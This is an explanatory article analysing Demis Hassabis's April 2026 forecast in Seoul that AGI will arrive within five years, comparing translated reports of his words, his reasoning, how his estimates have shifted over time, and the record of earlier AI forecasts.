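# Demis Hassabis's Seoul forecast: AGI within five years, with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution

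## What Hassabis said in Seoul

On 27 April 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said in Seoul that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years. AGI has no agreed definition, but Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. He added that the changes AI brings would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster.

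Hassabis was speaking at the signing of a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent to cooperate, between DeepMind and South Korea's science ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *CEO Hassabis* carried both remarks in its headline. English readers know the remarks mainly through Korean reports of what he said in English, which were then translated back into English, some by machine. Most of the resulting differences are small, but one changes the meaning of the forecast.

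### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. It is now Google's AI research laboratory, based in London, and is known largely for two systems.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean who ranked among the world's best players of Go (baduk in Korean), by four games to one at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul. Yi (2026), in *Google to open AI campus in Korea*, describes the match as the start of what people now regard as the modern era of AI. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was unconventional and helped decide that game. Back in Seoul two days after the signing, Hassabis called it the "most incredible moment" of the match and a sign that AI can be creative, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026).

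AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are both narrow systems, and neither can do the other's task. AGI would have to do both, along with everything else a human mind can do.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close, and the same week Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, put Hassabis's estimate at two to three years.

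### Some basic terms

In an interview for the podcast 20VC on 7 April 2026, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), Hassabis explained his choice of standard for AGI. He said in the transcript *Demis Hassabis* that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. A system that outdoes every human at some tasks but fails at others therefore does not yet qualify, however useful it may be. Other people set the bar lower or higher, which explains some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

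He expects AGI to be built on language models, perhaps with further inventions added. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it huge amounts of text, and often images and other data, and adjust the numbers until it predicts well what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Google's Gemini is one such model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it often loses that status within a year.

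An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on the results. A chatbot might suggest a fix for a faulty program, whereas an agent would edit the program, run it, read the error message and try again. One example is DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to design and improve algorithms.

Compute is the computing power that developers need to train, run and experiment with models. Experiments can take a lot of it because a new idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at a reasonable size before they can trust it. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark score is direct evidence only about the tasks in the set, and people often disagree about how far it carries over to other work.

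### The day in order

Hassabis met President Lee Jae-myung at the Blue House, the presidential office, and brought a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had both signed. The president said he often used Gemini and asked whether it was a bug when the program did things nobody had told it to do. Hassabis replied that imprecise instructions can send a model in a slightly different direction, and that safeguards would become essential as AI agents gained autonomy and AGI approached. The two also discussed jobs, basic income and international safety rules.

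President Lee asked Hassabis when AGI would come. Lee Sung Jun reports in *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul* that Hassabis said it would come within the next five years, "specifically by 2030". Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, gave a similar account in a press briefing after the meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*.

Hassabis then went to the Four Seasons Hotel to meet Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, and sign the memorandum, which covers joint research, training and AI safety. He remarked on the deliberate choice of hotel, called the AlphaGo match a signal flare for the dawn of AI, and then made the two predictions. He said a golden age of science could follow if people dealt successfully with the challenges of the transition. None of the reports includes a similar condition for the arrival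 of AGI or the size of the change.

A discussion with Korean researchers followed the signing, and the next day Hassabis met the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG. On 29 April, at a Google event for the tenth anniversary of the match, he again compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, in almost the same terms. Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) reported that comparison and the five-year forecast.

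### How the reports differ

Financial News, in *Hassabis* (2026), and DigitalToday also covered the signing in English. The signing and the presidential meeting took place on the same afternoon, and there are several accounts of each.

| Occasion | Report | When AGI arrives | Size and speed of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with the president | The Asia Business Daily, quoting Kim | "within the next five years, or as early as 2030" | Greater than the Industrial Revolution and much faster |
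| Meeting with the president | The Asia Business Daily, second translation | "Within the next five years, possibly by 2030" | The same |
| Meeting with the president | Lee Sung Jun | Within the next five years, "specifically by 2030" | Far greater than the Industrial Revolution and much faster |
| Signing | The Asia Business Daily | "within five years" | Ten times the impact of "previous industrial revolutions", ten times the pace |
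| Signing | Financial News | Headline: "within five years"; text: "brought forward by five years" | Ten times the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster |
| Signing | DigitalToday | "will arrive in 5 years" | No figure |

The wording that matters most is "brought forward by five years" in Financial News. Taken literally, it means that Hassabis had moved his date for AGI, for example from 2035 to 2030. This is almost certainly a mistranslation. The same article's headline reads "within five years", the other outlets at the ceremony agree with the headline, and Hassabis had said on 20VC three weeks earlier that his estimate had not really changed since 2010. The error probably comes from an everyday Korean idiom, common before exams and elections, in which an event "has come to five years ahead", meaning that it is now five years away. A translator who read "ahead" as "forward" would produce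 the wording in Financial News.

The versions of Kim's account differ more subtly. "As early as 2030" makes 2030 the earliest likely date, while "by 2030" makes it the latest. The first two rows of the table are translations of one Korean article, so that difference, at least, comes from translation and is not evidence of what Hassabis said. Five years from the day of the meeting ends in April 2031, so the safest reading is probably "around 2030", and the exact year is too uncertain to rely on.

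The wording of the historical comparison is similarly uncertain. "Previous industrial revolutions", in the plural, could include electricity and the computer, whereas "the Industrial Revolution" normally means the change that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Korean does not require writers to mark the plural, so a translator could choose either. His remarks in English settle the question, since he used the singular on 20VC and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him in June speaking of "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution".

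The translated reports are an uncertain guide to Hassabis's exact words. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"* carries a notice that AI translation services helped to produce it, and it spells the science minister's name in more than one way. Written statements from the day do not help with the wording. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) does not mention AGI, and neither does the remark by Hassabis that the ministry passed to reporters, as Yi gives it, or his short X post about the agreement. The forecast therefore rests on journalists at the signing and on Kim's briefing. Their accounts, which cover two separate conversations, agree well enough to leave little doubt about the substance.

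### A probability or a deadline

When the 20VC interviewer asked how close AGI was, Hassabis said that he had "a probability distribution around the timings" and that there was "a very good chance of it being within the next five years". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* kept the "very good chance" when it reported the interview. The reports from Seoul omit that qualifier and state that AGI "will arrive".

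A probability distribution spreads a forecaster's belief over many possible dates. Hassabis did not put a number on "very good chance", but suppose for illustration that he meant 75%. That would leave a one in four chance that AGI comes more than five years from now, possibly much later. If April 2031 passes without AGI, his statement at the signing will have been wrong, but his podcast answer will only be somewhat less credible, because forecasts made with 75% confidence should miss a quarter of the time. This makes it harder to hold him to the podcast answer, but the two claims are different, and a government or company planning for 2031 should want to know which one it has been given.

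Hassabis may have hedged less in Seoul. People shorten their remarks at ceremonies, and Kim's account of the private meeting, in which AGI "will become a reality", has no hedge either. But a hedge is easily lost when a remark passes through an interpreter, a reporter and a headline writer. The podcast answer seems the better guide to his view in April, since it is in his own English and responds to a direct question about timing.

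The forecast became still more definite after Hassabis left Seoul. In The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon* (another spelling of the science minister's name), Bae cites Google DeepMind as predicting that the AGI era will arrive by 2030. This attributes the prediction to the company and names a year, whereas Hassabis had given his own estimate of a good chance.

### Two claims

Hassabis made two claims in Seoul, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The first is that a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain will probably exist by about 2031. The relevant evidence is what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what they still lack. The second claim is about the size and speed of the change that follows, and the evidence on it comes mostly from economics and history.

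The two claims also cover different periods. Hassabis forecast AGI within five years, but on 20VC he explained that ten times the speed meant the change would be "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". He was less precise about the size of the impact. He introduced the tenfold figure with "I sometimes quantify" and did not say how the impact would be measured. His examples from the Industrial Revolution were modern medicine, the fall in child mortality from around 40%, and a great deal of social disruption, which have no common unit of measurement.

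A reader could accept one claim and reject the other. AGI might arrive within five years but spread slowly, because companies take years to reorganise and factories and power stations take years to build. Or AGI might arrive a decade late, while agents that fall well short of a human mind change the economy anyway.

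## Hassabis's case for five years

Hassabis has not written down an argument for his date, but he gave the pieces of one in a series of interviews in the spring of 2026. He spoke to 20VC on 7 April, at a conference on 20 April that the investment firm Sequoia describes on its page *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), and to the start-up investor Y Combinator shortly before he flew to Korea. He spoke to Axios in May, and Stanford published a conversation with him in June.

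In summary, Hassabis argues that general intelligence is possible because people have it. The methods behind today's models work so well that they will almost certainly be part of the first AGI, and they still improve with more compute. In 2026 the models began to do useful work as agents. They still lack a few abilities, and there is about an even chance that scaling up and refining the known methods will supply all of them. If not, one or two new ideas should be enough, and every leading laboratory is looking for them.

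Most of these steps support the view that AGI is coming fairly soon, but it is less clear how they lead to five years rather than ten or fifteen.

### The brain as proof

Hassabis said at Stanford that he thinks the human mind is an approximate Turing machine (McDowell, 2026). Alan Turing described this simple imaginary machine in the 1930s. It reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, and Turing argued that it could carry out any calculation for which there is a definite procedure. If Hassabis is right about the mind, a computer with enough time and memory can in principle do whatever a mind does. He also told Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast that nobody has so far found anything non-computable in the universe (Versolexis, *The Future of Intelligence*).

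In the Sequoia conversation that *Google DeepMind CEO* (2026) reproduces, Hassabis uses AlphaFold to answer the worry that the brain, like much else in nature, depends on quantum effects that ordinary computers handle badly. Protein folding involves hydrogen bonds and other very small-scale effects, so people could reasonably have expected it to need a quantum simulation, but an ordinary neural network found good approximate answers. This is only one case, and it concerns proteins rather than thought, but it shows that a classical computer can sometimes approximate the answer to a problem that seems to need quantum simulation.

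Few people in the field would dispute that general intelligence is possible, but proof that something is possible has no bearing on when it will be achieved. People had always known from watching birds that flight was possible, and that didn't help them predict when they would build an aircraft.

### Three methods that work

The Y Combinator interviewer named three methods and asked how much of the final design for AGI already exists. According to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis was "pretty sure" the design would include all three, and he could not imagine the field discovering in a couple of years that they were a dead end.

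Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next and gains most of its knowledge. A model predicts the next line of a proof better if it has picked up some mathematics along the way, and the same is true of law, chemistry and other subjects.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusts itself to repeat what was rewarded. DeepMind's first big result came from this method. Its program had to play the video game Pong using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, and for months it could not win a point. Then it won one, and soon it was winning whole games. Developers of language models now use the same principle after pre-training. Sometimes people rate the model's answers, and sometimes a program checks them, as it can with arithmetic or code.

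In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This lets it use more computation on harder questions and gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. Hassabis regards this as AlphaGo's method applied to language, but he thinks it is still crude. When he plays chess against Gemini and reads its reasoning, he sees it consider a move, identify it as a blunder, fail to find a better one and play it anyway. He suspects that one or two adjustments might fix such gaps, but he offered no evidence for this.

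Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with Hassabis and considers language models a dead end on the way to AGI. Hassabis replied in Davos in January 2026 that the only open question is whether such models will be the key component of AGI or the only component, as Kantrowitz reports in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*.

These methods already work. Expecting them to be part of the final system is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, since it is hard to see why anyone would discard so much that works. It is also a weak claim, because a component can exist long before the system that uses it, as wheels existed for several thousand years before cars.

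### Why compute is the bottleneck

Asked on 20VC what holds the field back most, Hassabis named compute. He has two reasons, and they support different parts of his argument.

The obvious reason is scale. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, described by scaling laws, as developers add compute, along with data and parameters (the adjustable numbers). In the simplest form, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the compute and b is a small positive number. If b were 0.05, a plausible value, every tenfold increase in compute would cut that error by about 11%. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, and the next 11% cut, from 10 to 100, takes 90.

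This fits what Hassabis says about the returns. In Versolexis's transcript of the 20VC interview, he recalls that performance almost doubled with each of the early generations of language models and says that this had to slow down eventually. He calls today's gains smaller than at the start but still very substantial. In January he had told Kantrowitz that there was some truth in the worry about data running out, but that there was still plenty to gain from known techniques in pre-training, later training and reasoning. He is well placed to judge because he sees results that DeepMind does not publish, but he was also running a company that was spending heavily on the bet that these gains would continue.

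However, scaling laws describe prediction error rather than the abilities that AGI requires. Some abilities have appeared as the error fell, and more may follow, but others might not. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training will not start to learn on the job just because it predicts better, unless its designers find a way for new experience to change it. The continued gains from scaling therefore account for only part of what AGI requires.

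His other reason is that researchers also need compute for their experiments, and he calls the cloud "our workbench". If larger versions of today's models turn out not to be enough, the chips used to train them can also be used to search for what is missing. This is probably the strongest feature of his case.

But no chip can do both jobs at once. Hassabis told StationLM's interviewer that nobody has enough spare compute to build two different frontier models at full size. When Google merged its AI groups, it pooled their machines so that it could build one very large model instead of two or three smaller ones. Google also has to run Gemini inside more than a dozen products with over a billion users each. Hassabis expects people to use up any computing power that becomes available for running models, for instance on swarms of agents. More chips will help, but a good share of them will go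 to serving customers rather than developing models.

### What agents added in 2026

DeepMind has worked on agents since it began, and Hassabis considers them the only route to AGI because a general intelligence has to pursue goals, not just answer questions. At Stanford he said that agents had become useful in people's work that year. In May he told Axios that agents were "really happening now" and that one could imagine how useful they would be after another year. Axios linked this to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and reported that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible.

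Hassabis was more guarded with Y Combinator a few weeks earlier. People were running dozens of agents for 40 hours at a time, he said, but he had not yet seen output that justified the effort. He said he could now prototype Theme Park, a game that took him six months at 17, in half an hour, but nobody had used AI coding tools to make a chart-topping game. He expected results of that kind within six to twelve months.

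In one field the results came sooner than he expected. In the same interview he guessed that AI was perhaps a couple of years from solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Less than five months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

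The solution favours his argument, and suggests that in April he was too cautious about how far existing methods could go. But it does not settle the harder part, because Hassabis had said in advance that solving such a problem would be less impressive than coming up with a new set of problems that mathematicians thought worth a lifetime's work. Who had the idea for the Navier–Stokes method also matters a good deal to his argument, and that is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

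### Even odds on a new idea

Hassabis gives nearly the same list of what AI still lacks in each interview: continual learning, better memory, long-term planning, and consistency, meaning that a system should not fail at easy things while it succeeds at hard ones. Small improvements to existing techniques might be enough to provide all of these, or the field might need "one or two big ideas". He put the odds at about 50-50 in interviews with both Y Combinator and 20VC.

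Those odds are rough. At Davos in January he said that, if pushed, he would side with the people who think one or two more big innovations are necessary. On the podcast with Fry he said he expected to need both scale and new ideas. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised a talk he gave after stepping down as chief executive, he still expected one or two breakthroughs comparable to transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) or the reinforcement learning in AlphaGo. A newsletter summary is thin evidence, but it is consistent with his other statements. He seems to put the chance that something is missing at even or modestly higher.

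How does an even chance of needing a breakthrough fit with a "very good chance" of AGI within five years? Let *a* be the chance of AGI by 2031 if the known methods are enough, and *b* the chance if they are not. At even odds the overall chance is

P = ½*a* + ½*b*.

Hassabis has given no figure for *a* or *b*, so the numbers here are guesses. For *b*, suppose that an idea on the scale he has in mind turns up about once every five years on average, which was roughly the pace of the past decade if one counts AlphaGo in 2016 and the transformer in 2017. If such ideas arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 63%, and of at least two is 26%. If AGI is equally likely to need one or two, *b* is about 45%. With *a* at 90%, the overall chance is about two in three, which many people would call very good.

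With *a* at 60%, though, P falls to just over half, and there is no strong reason to prefer 90% to 60%. Even odds that the known methods are enough would mean lower odds that they will be enough *by 2031*, since they could still need ten more years of chips, data and tinkering. The estimate of *b* is also on the high side, because it assumes that a new idea is useful from the day somebody has it.

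### Why he expects laboratories with new ideas to pull ahead

Hassabis thinks the field is getting less and less from its last set of ideas. On 20VC he predicted that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would have a growing advantage over the next few years. He thought three or four leading laboratories were already pulling away from the rest, partly because their own coding and mathematics tools help them build the next generation of models. This emphasis on new algorithms is in slight tension with the claim that compute is the main bottleneck, unless laboratories need compute mainly to test which of their ideas work.

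The prediction also reflects well on DeepMind. In the same interview, Hassabis credited Google's research groups and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, and said he would back them to make the next ones. Even if 90% is too high, the claim has some basis, because transformers and much of modern reinforcement learning came from those groups.

The doubtful part of the argument is how long an inventor keeps the advantage. Hassabis said that developers of open models, which anyone can download, take about six months to work out and rebuild the leaders' advances. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.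 Neither figure suggests that the leaders are out of reach, although such comparisons leave out the leaders' unreleased models. This may not matter much for the date of AGI. If ideas spread in months, other developers will soon have any breakthrough, so the forecast does not depend on DeepMind being the one to make it.

### What he takes from AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Hassabis thinks that one or two ideas are still missing, and he expects them soon largely because he has seen one approach work twice, on problems that other people thought were much further from a solution.

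Google DeepMind (2026) puts the number of possible positions in Go at 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can examine more than a tiny fraction of them. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined handwritten rules with brute-force search. That approach never worked for Go, where every piece is worth the same and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. AlphaGo learned this intuition with neural networks that picked out a few promising moves and estimated who was winning. Its search then played forward from those moves and ignored nearly all the others.

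Hassabis saw protein folding as a similar problem. A protein could in theory fold in even more ways than a game of Go could be played, and biologists had worked out only about 150,000 structures for some 200 million known proteins. He said at Stanford that most people thought a solution was at least 10 or 20 years away. The comparison is looser than he makes it sound, because AlphaFold refines a predicted structure over several passes rather than playing out alternatives as AlphaGo does. But in both systems, a network learned from examples where to look, which made an otherwise impossible search manageable.

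He has generalised quite boldly from this, conjecturing in his Nobel lecture that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model the patterns found in nature. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2025 *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he admitted that he had meant the conjecture to be a little provocative.

He was more careful when speaking with Y Combinator, and gave three conditions for a success like AlphaFold. The problem should involve a vast number of possible combinations and have a clear objective, such as winning a game or minimising a protein's energy. There should also be enough data, or a simulator that can produce more. Drug discovery meets these conditions, in his view. So does much of mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and this may be why AI exceeded his expectations there.

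The abilities he lists as missing fit his three conditions less well. Planning over years would need a simulator of the real world. He said as much in *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* (2026), where he hoped that accurate simulators would one day let a system try out decisions as AlphaGo tried out moves. Originality is harder still, because he wants a system that could invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and nobody knows how to score depth or beauty in a way that a machine could train on. Continual learning has a precedent in AlphaGo's successors, which kept building on what they already knew, but they did so inside games. He told Kantrowitz that it remained to be seen whether such techniques would work in the messy real world. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are good evidence about problems that meet the three conditions, but applying that evidence to the problems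 that remain before AGI is an extrapolation.

### Where the five years come from, and what could delay them

None of the reasons given so far leads specifically to five years, a figure that seems to come from an older forecast. When Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, Shane Legg extrapolated growth in compute and progress in algorithms, and they concluded that AGI would take about 20 years. Hassabis told the Sequoia audience that the field was still on schedule.

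Such an extrapolation depends on how much compute and how good an algorithm would be enough for AGI, which nobody knew in 2010 and nobody knows now. The founders deserve credit for betting on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), reinforcement learning and graphics chips when most academics thought the whole project hopeless. But Hassabis said at Stanford that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet, without having to act in the world. The forecast stayed the same even though the route to AGI changed. This may be because it rests on something deep about the growth of computing, or because the date was never closely tied to how AGI would come about.

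The date could slip for ordinary reasons. A shortage of chips, electricity or money would hold back both the larger models and the experiments. The returns to scale could also keep shrinking until the next tenfold increase was no longer worth the cost.

A late breakthrough would also push AGI past the five years, and earlier ideas have taken years to reach general systems. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the public noticed what it could do when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. AlphaGo won in Seoul in 2016, and by Hassabis's own account its ideas are only now returning in reasoning models. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and that idea takes even half as long to reach a general system, somebody has to have it very soon for the forecast to hold. The leading laboratories now have far more compute and staff than they did in 2017, so the lag is probably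 shorter, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Or the list of missing abilities could be longer than it looks. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which Hassabis listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses, and thought AGI was three to five years away. Reasoning has improved enormously since then, but the other abilities are all still on the list, and continual learning is now a prominent addition.

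His strict definition makes this more serious, because a system that lacks any one of the brain's abilities does not count, so the last ability to arrive determines the date. If four abilities each had an independent 85% chance of arriving by 2031, there would be only about a 50% chance of having all four by then. They are probably not independent, since a good way for models to absorb new experience might solve both continual learning and memory, and perhaps help with planning. Hassabis's "one or two" ideas depend on something like this.

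## How his date has moved, and how far such forecasts can be trusted

Interviewers have asked Hassabis many times when he expects AGI, and he usually answers in years from now. "Five years" means a later date each time he says it, so to make his answers comparable, the table converts them into calendar years, counting from the month he spoke.

| When | Occasion | His estimate | In calendar years |
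|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind, as he recalls it | About 20 years | About 2030 |
| November 2015 | Lecture at the British Museum | "many decades away" | 2045 or later, if "many" means at least three |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | Perhaps "just a few years" | Roughly 2026 to 2028 |
| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
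| 2025 | Debate in Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | Even chance by about 2030 |
| August 2025 | Guardian interview | Five to 10 years, "possibly the lower end" | August 2030 to August 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | "the same kind of timeline" | Even chance by about 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI summit in India | "five to eight years", or "within the next five years" | February 2031 to February 2034, or by February 2031 |
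| April 2026 | 20VC and Seoul | Within five years | By April 2031 |
| After the Seoul visit | LinkedIn | "3-4 years" | 2029 to 2030 |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Axios interview | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | 2029 or 2030 |
| July 2026 | Semafor interview | Two to five years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| July 2026 | His own essay | "a few short years" | No clear range |
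| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal interview | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Some of these rows are better sourced than others. The World Economic Forum provides a transcript for Davos and McDowell provides one for Stanford, but software produced both, and the Stanford transcript renders "2030" as "20, 30". Hassabis wrote the July estimate himself, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The Guardian range comes from PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*, which quotes the interview, and the Semafor range comes from a newsletter, The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*.

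Reports differ on what he said in India. Business Today (2026) gives his words as "maybe in the next five to eight years", while Outlook Business's *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) gives them as "maybe within the next five years". He may have used both phrases.

Kanchwala and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) both describe his latest interview, with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal. The two-to-three-year estimate therefore dates from October, not from the week in August when he stepped down as chief executive.

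### Four years nearer, or hardly any change

The midpoint of Hassabis's August 2025 range is February 2033, and the midpoint of his October 2026 range is April 2029. By this measure, his forecast date for AGI moved three years and ten months earlier in fourteen months.

The change was probably smaller than this. Hassabis told the Guardian that he leaned towards the lower end of his range, so his real estimate may have been closer to August 2030, in which case the date moved by sixteen months.

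The choice of starting point matters even more. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was probably three to five years away, a midpoint of January 2029. Measured from there, the date has slipped by three months in 21 months. His estimate was about 2029 at the start of 2025, the early 2030s that summer, about 2030 in the spring of 2026 and 2029 again in the autumn. Some of this movement may be noise, since people who answer the same question repeatedly on stage don't work out the answer afresh each time.

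The Wall Street Journal compared the October estimate with the three to five years he had given earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is just the passing of time. If he gave the earlier range in April, the same dates were about two and a half to four and a half years away by October. That would mean he brought the near end forward by about half a year and the far end by about a year and a half, so most of the change came from dropping the later dates.

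His range was five years wide in August 2025 and is now one year wide. This narrowing is harder to justify than the shift in the midpoint, because in the spring he still gave even odds that AGI would need at least one big new idea, and nobody can predict the date of a discovery to within a year. He may have become more confident that the known methods will be enough, or he may have meant "two to three years" loosely. Neither Kanchwala nor InternetUA reports a probability.

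Kanchwala quotes Hassabis as also telling the Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Taken literally, this is slightly odd, because a forecaster who expects next month's news to bring the date nearer already has a reason to bring it nearer today. Good forecasts should therefore move in both directions, and a long run of changes in one direction suggests that the forecaster started out too cautious. A short run can also come from luck, if the news keeps beating reasonable expectations, as it arguably did in 2026, at least in mathematics. If Hassabis is still adjusting too slowly, AGI could arrive even sooner than he now thinks.

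### Whether he is on track since 2010

Hassabis told 20VC that the field was "pretty much on track" and that Shane Legg's old blog posts were still online for anyone to check, according to Versolexis. One of them, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, dates from the end of 2009, shortly before Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind.

Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The mean of his probability distribution was 2028, because he also put a fair amount of probability on the 2030s. He was 90% sure that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. Hassabis's memory of "around 20 years" is a fair summary of this, if a little generous. 2025 has passed, but the 90% range extends for another ten years.

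Legg's reasoning has held up unevenly. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicted about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The American machine Frontier passed that mark in 2022, about two years later than he predicted. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was algorithms, but in 2026 Hassabis named compute as the biggest bottleneck. Legg also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex. Powerful generative models did come, but from the transformer, which was invented after he wrote.

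In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that Legg could not be 90% sure of such a narrow window without explaining why other well-informed people disagreed. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates roughly similar to his, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. In 2011 he gave a wider spread, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

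Those three figures allow a rough test of what "on track" implies. They fit a log-normal curve fairly well, that is, a bell curve stretched out towards later dates. On that curve there was about a 42% chance of AGI by April 2026 and a 59% chance by April 2031. AGI had not arrived by April 2026, at least by Hassabis's definition, so the chance of its arriving in the next five years was

(0.59 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.3.

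Someone who had kept to Legg's 2011 forecast, and updated only on the fact that AGI hadn't arrived yet, would have put the chance at about 30%, well below Hassabis's "very good chance". His central date has barely moved since 2010, but he must be much more confident in it because of what he has seen since.

His statements in between also fit poorly with a steady forecast. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quotes him telling television professionals that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away". DeepMind was then five years into its supposed twenty years. A year later, according to Android Authority (2016), his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told a London conference that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, which would put it in 2036 at the earliest.

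The two men may have privately believed in the 2030 date while sounding more cautious in public. Legg mentioned in his blog comments that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. In 2015 Hassabis was also answering questions about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, so a reassuring date would have been convenient. Or he may really have thought in 2015 that AGI was decades away, and now remember his views as steadier than they were. If the first explanation is right, his public dates are an uncertain guide to what he privately thinks, and that could be true in 2026 as well. If the second is right, his forecast has changed since 2010. By May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he was saying that human-level AI could be just a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few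 years'*).

Legg himself now seems to expect Hassabis's kind of AGI a few years later than Hassabis does. He distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so around 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI. The two founders may therefore agree about the technology more than their dates suggest.

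### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI were too early. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person fairly often in a five-minute typed conversation, but that took about 25 years longer. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

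These failures are a reason for caution, but perhaps a weaker one than people often assume. Simon had programs that proved simple theorems, but none that could hold a conversation or write software. Wrong predictions of AGI made when AI could do so little don't tell us much about predictions made now that it can do far more. They do show that clever people close to the work can make early progress and wrongly think they are most of the way there.

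More recent forecasts are harder to score, because many of their dates haven't arrived. AI Impacts (2018) describes a survey of 60 people at a 2011 AGI conference, nearly half of whom expected AGI before 2030. They could still be right. Like Legg's acquaintances, though, they had chosen to spend several days at a conference about AGI.

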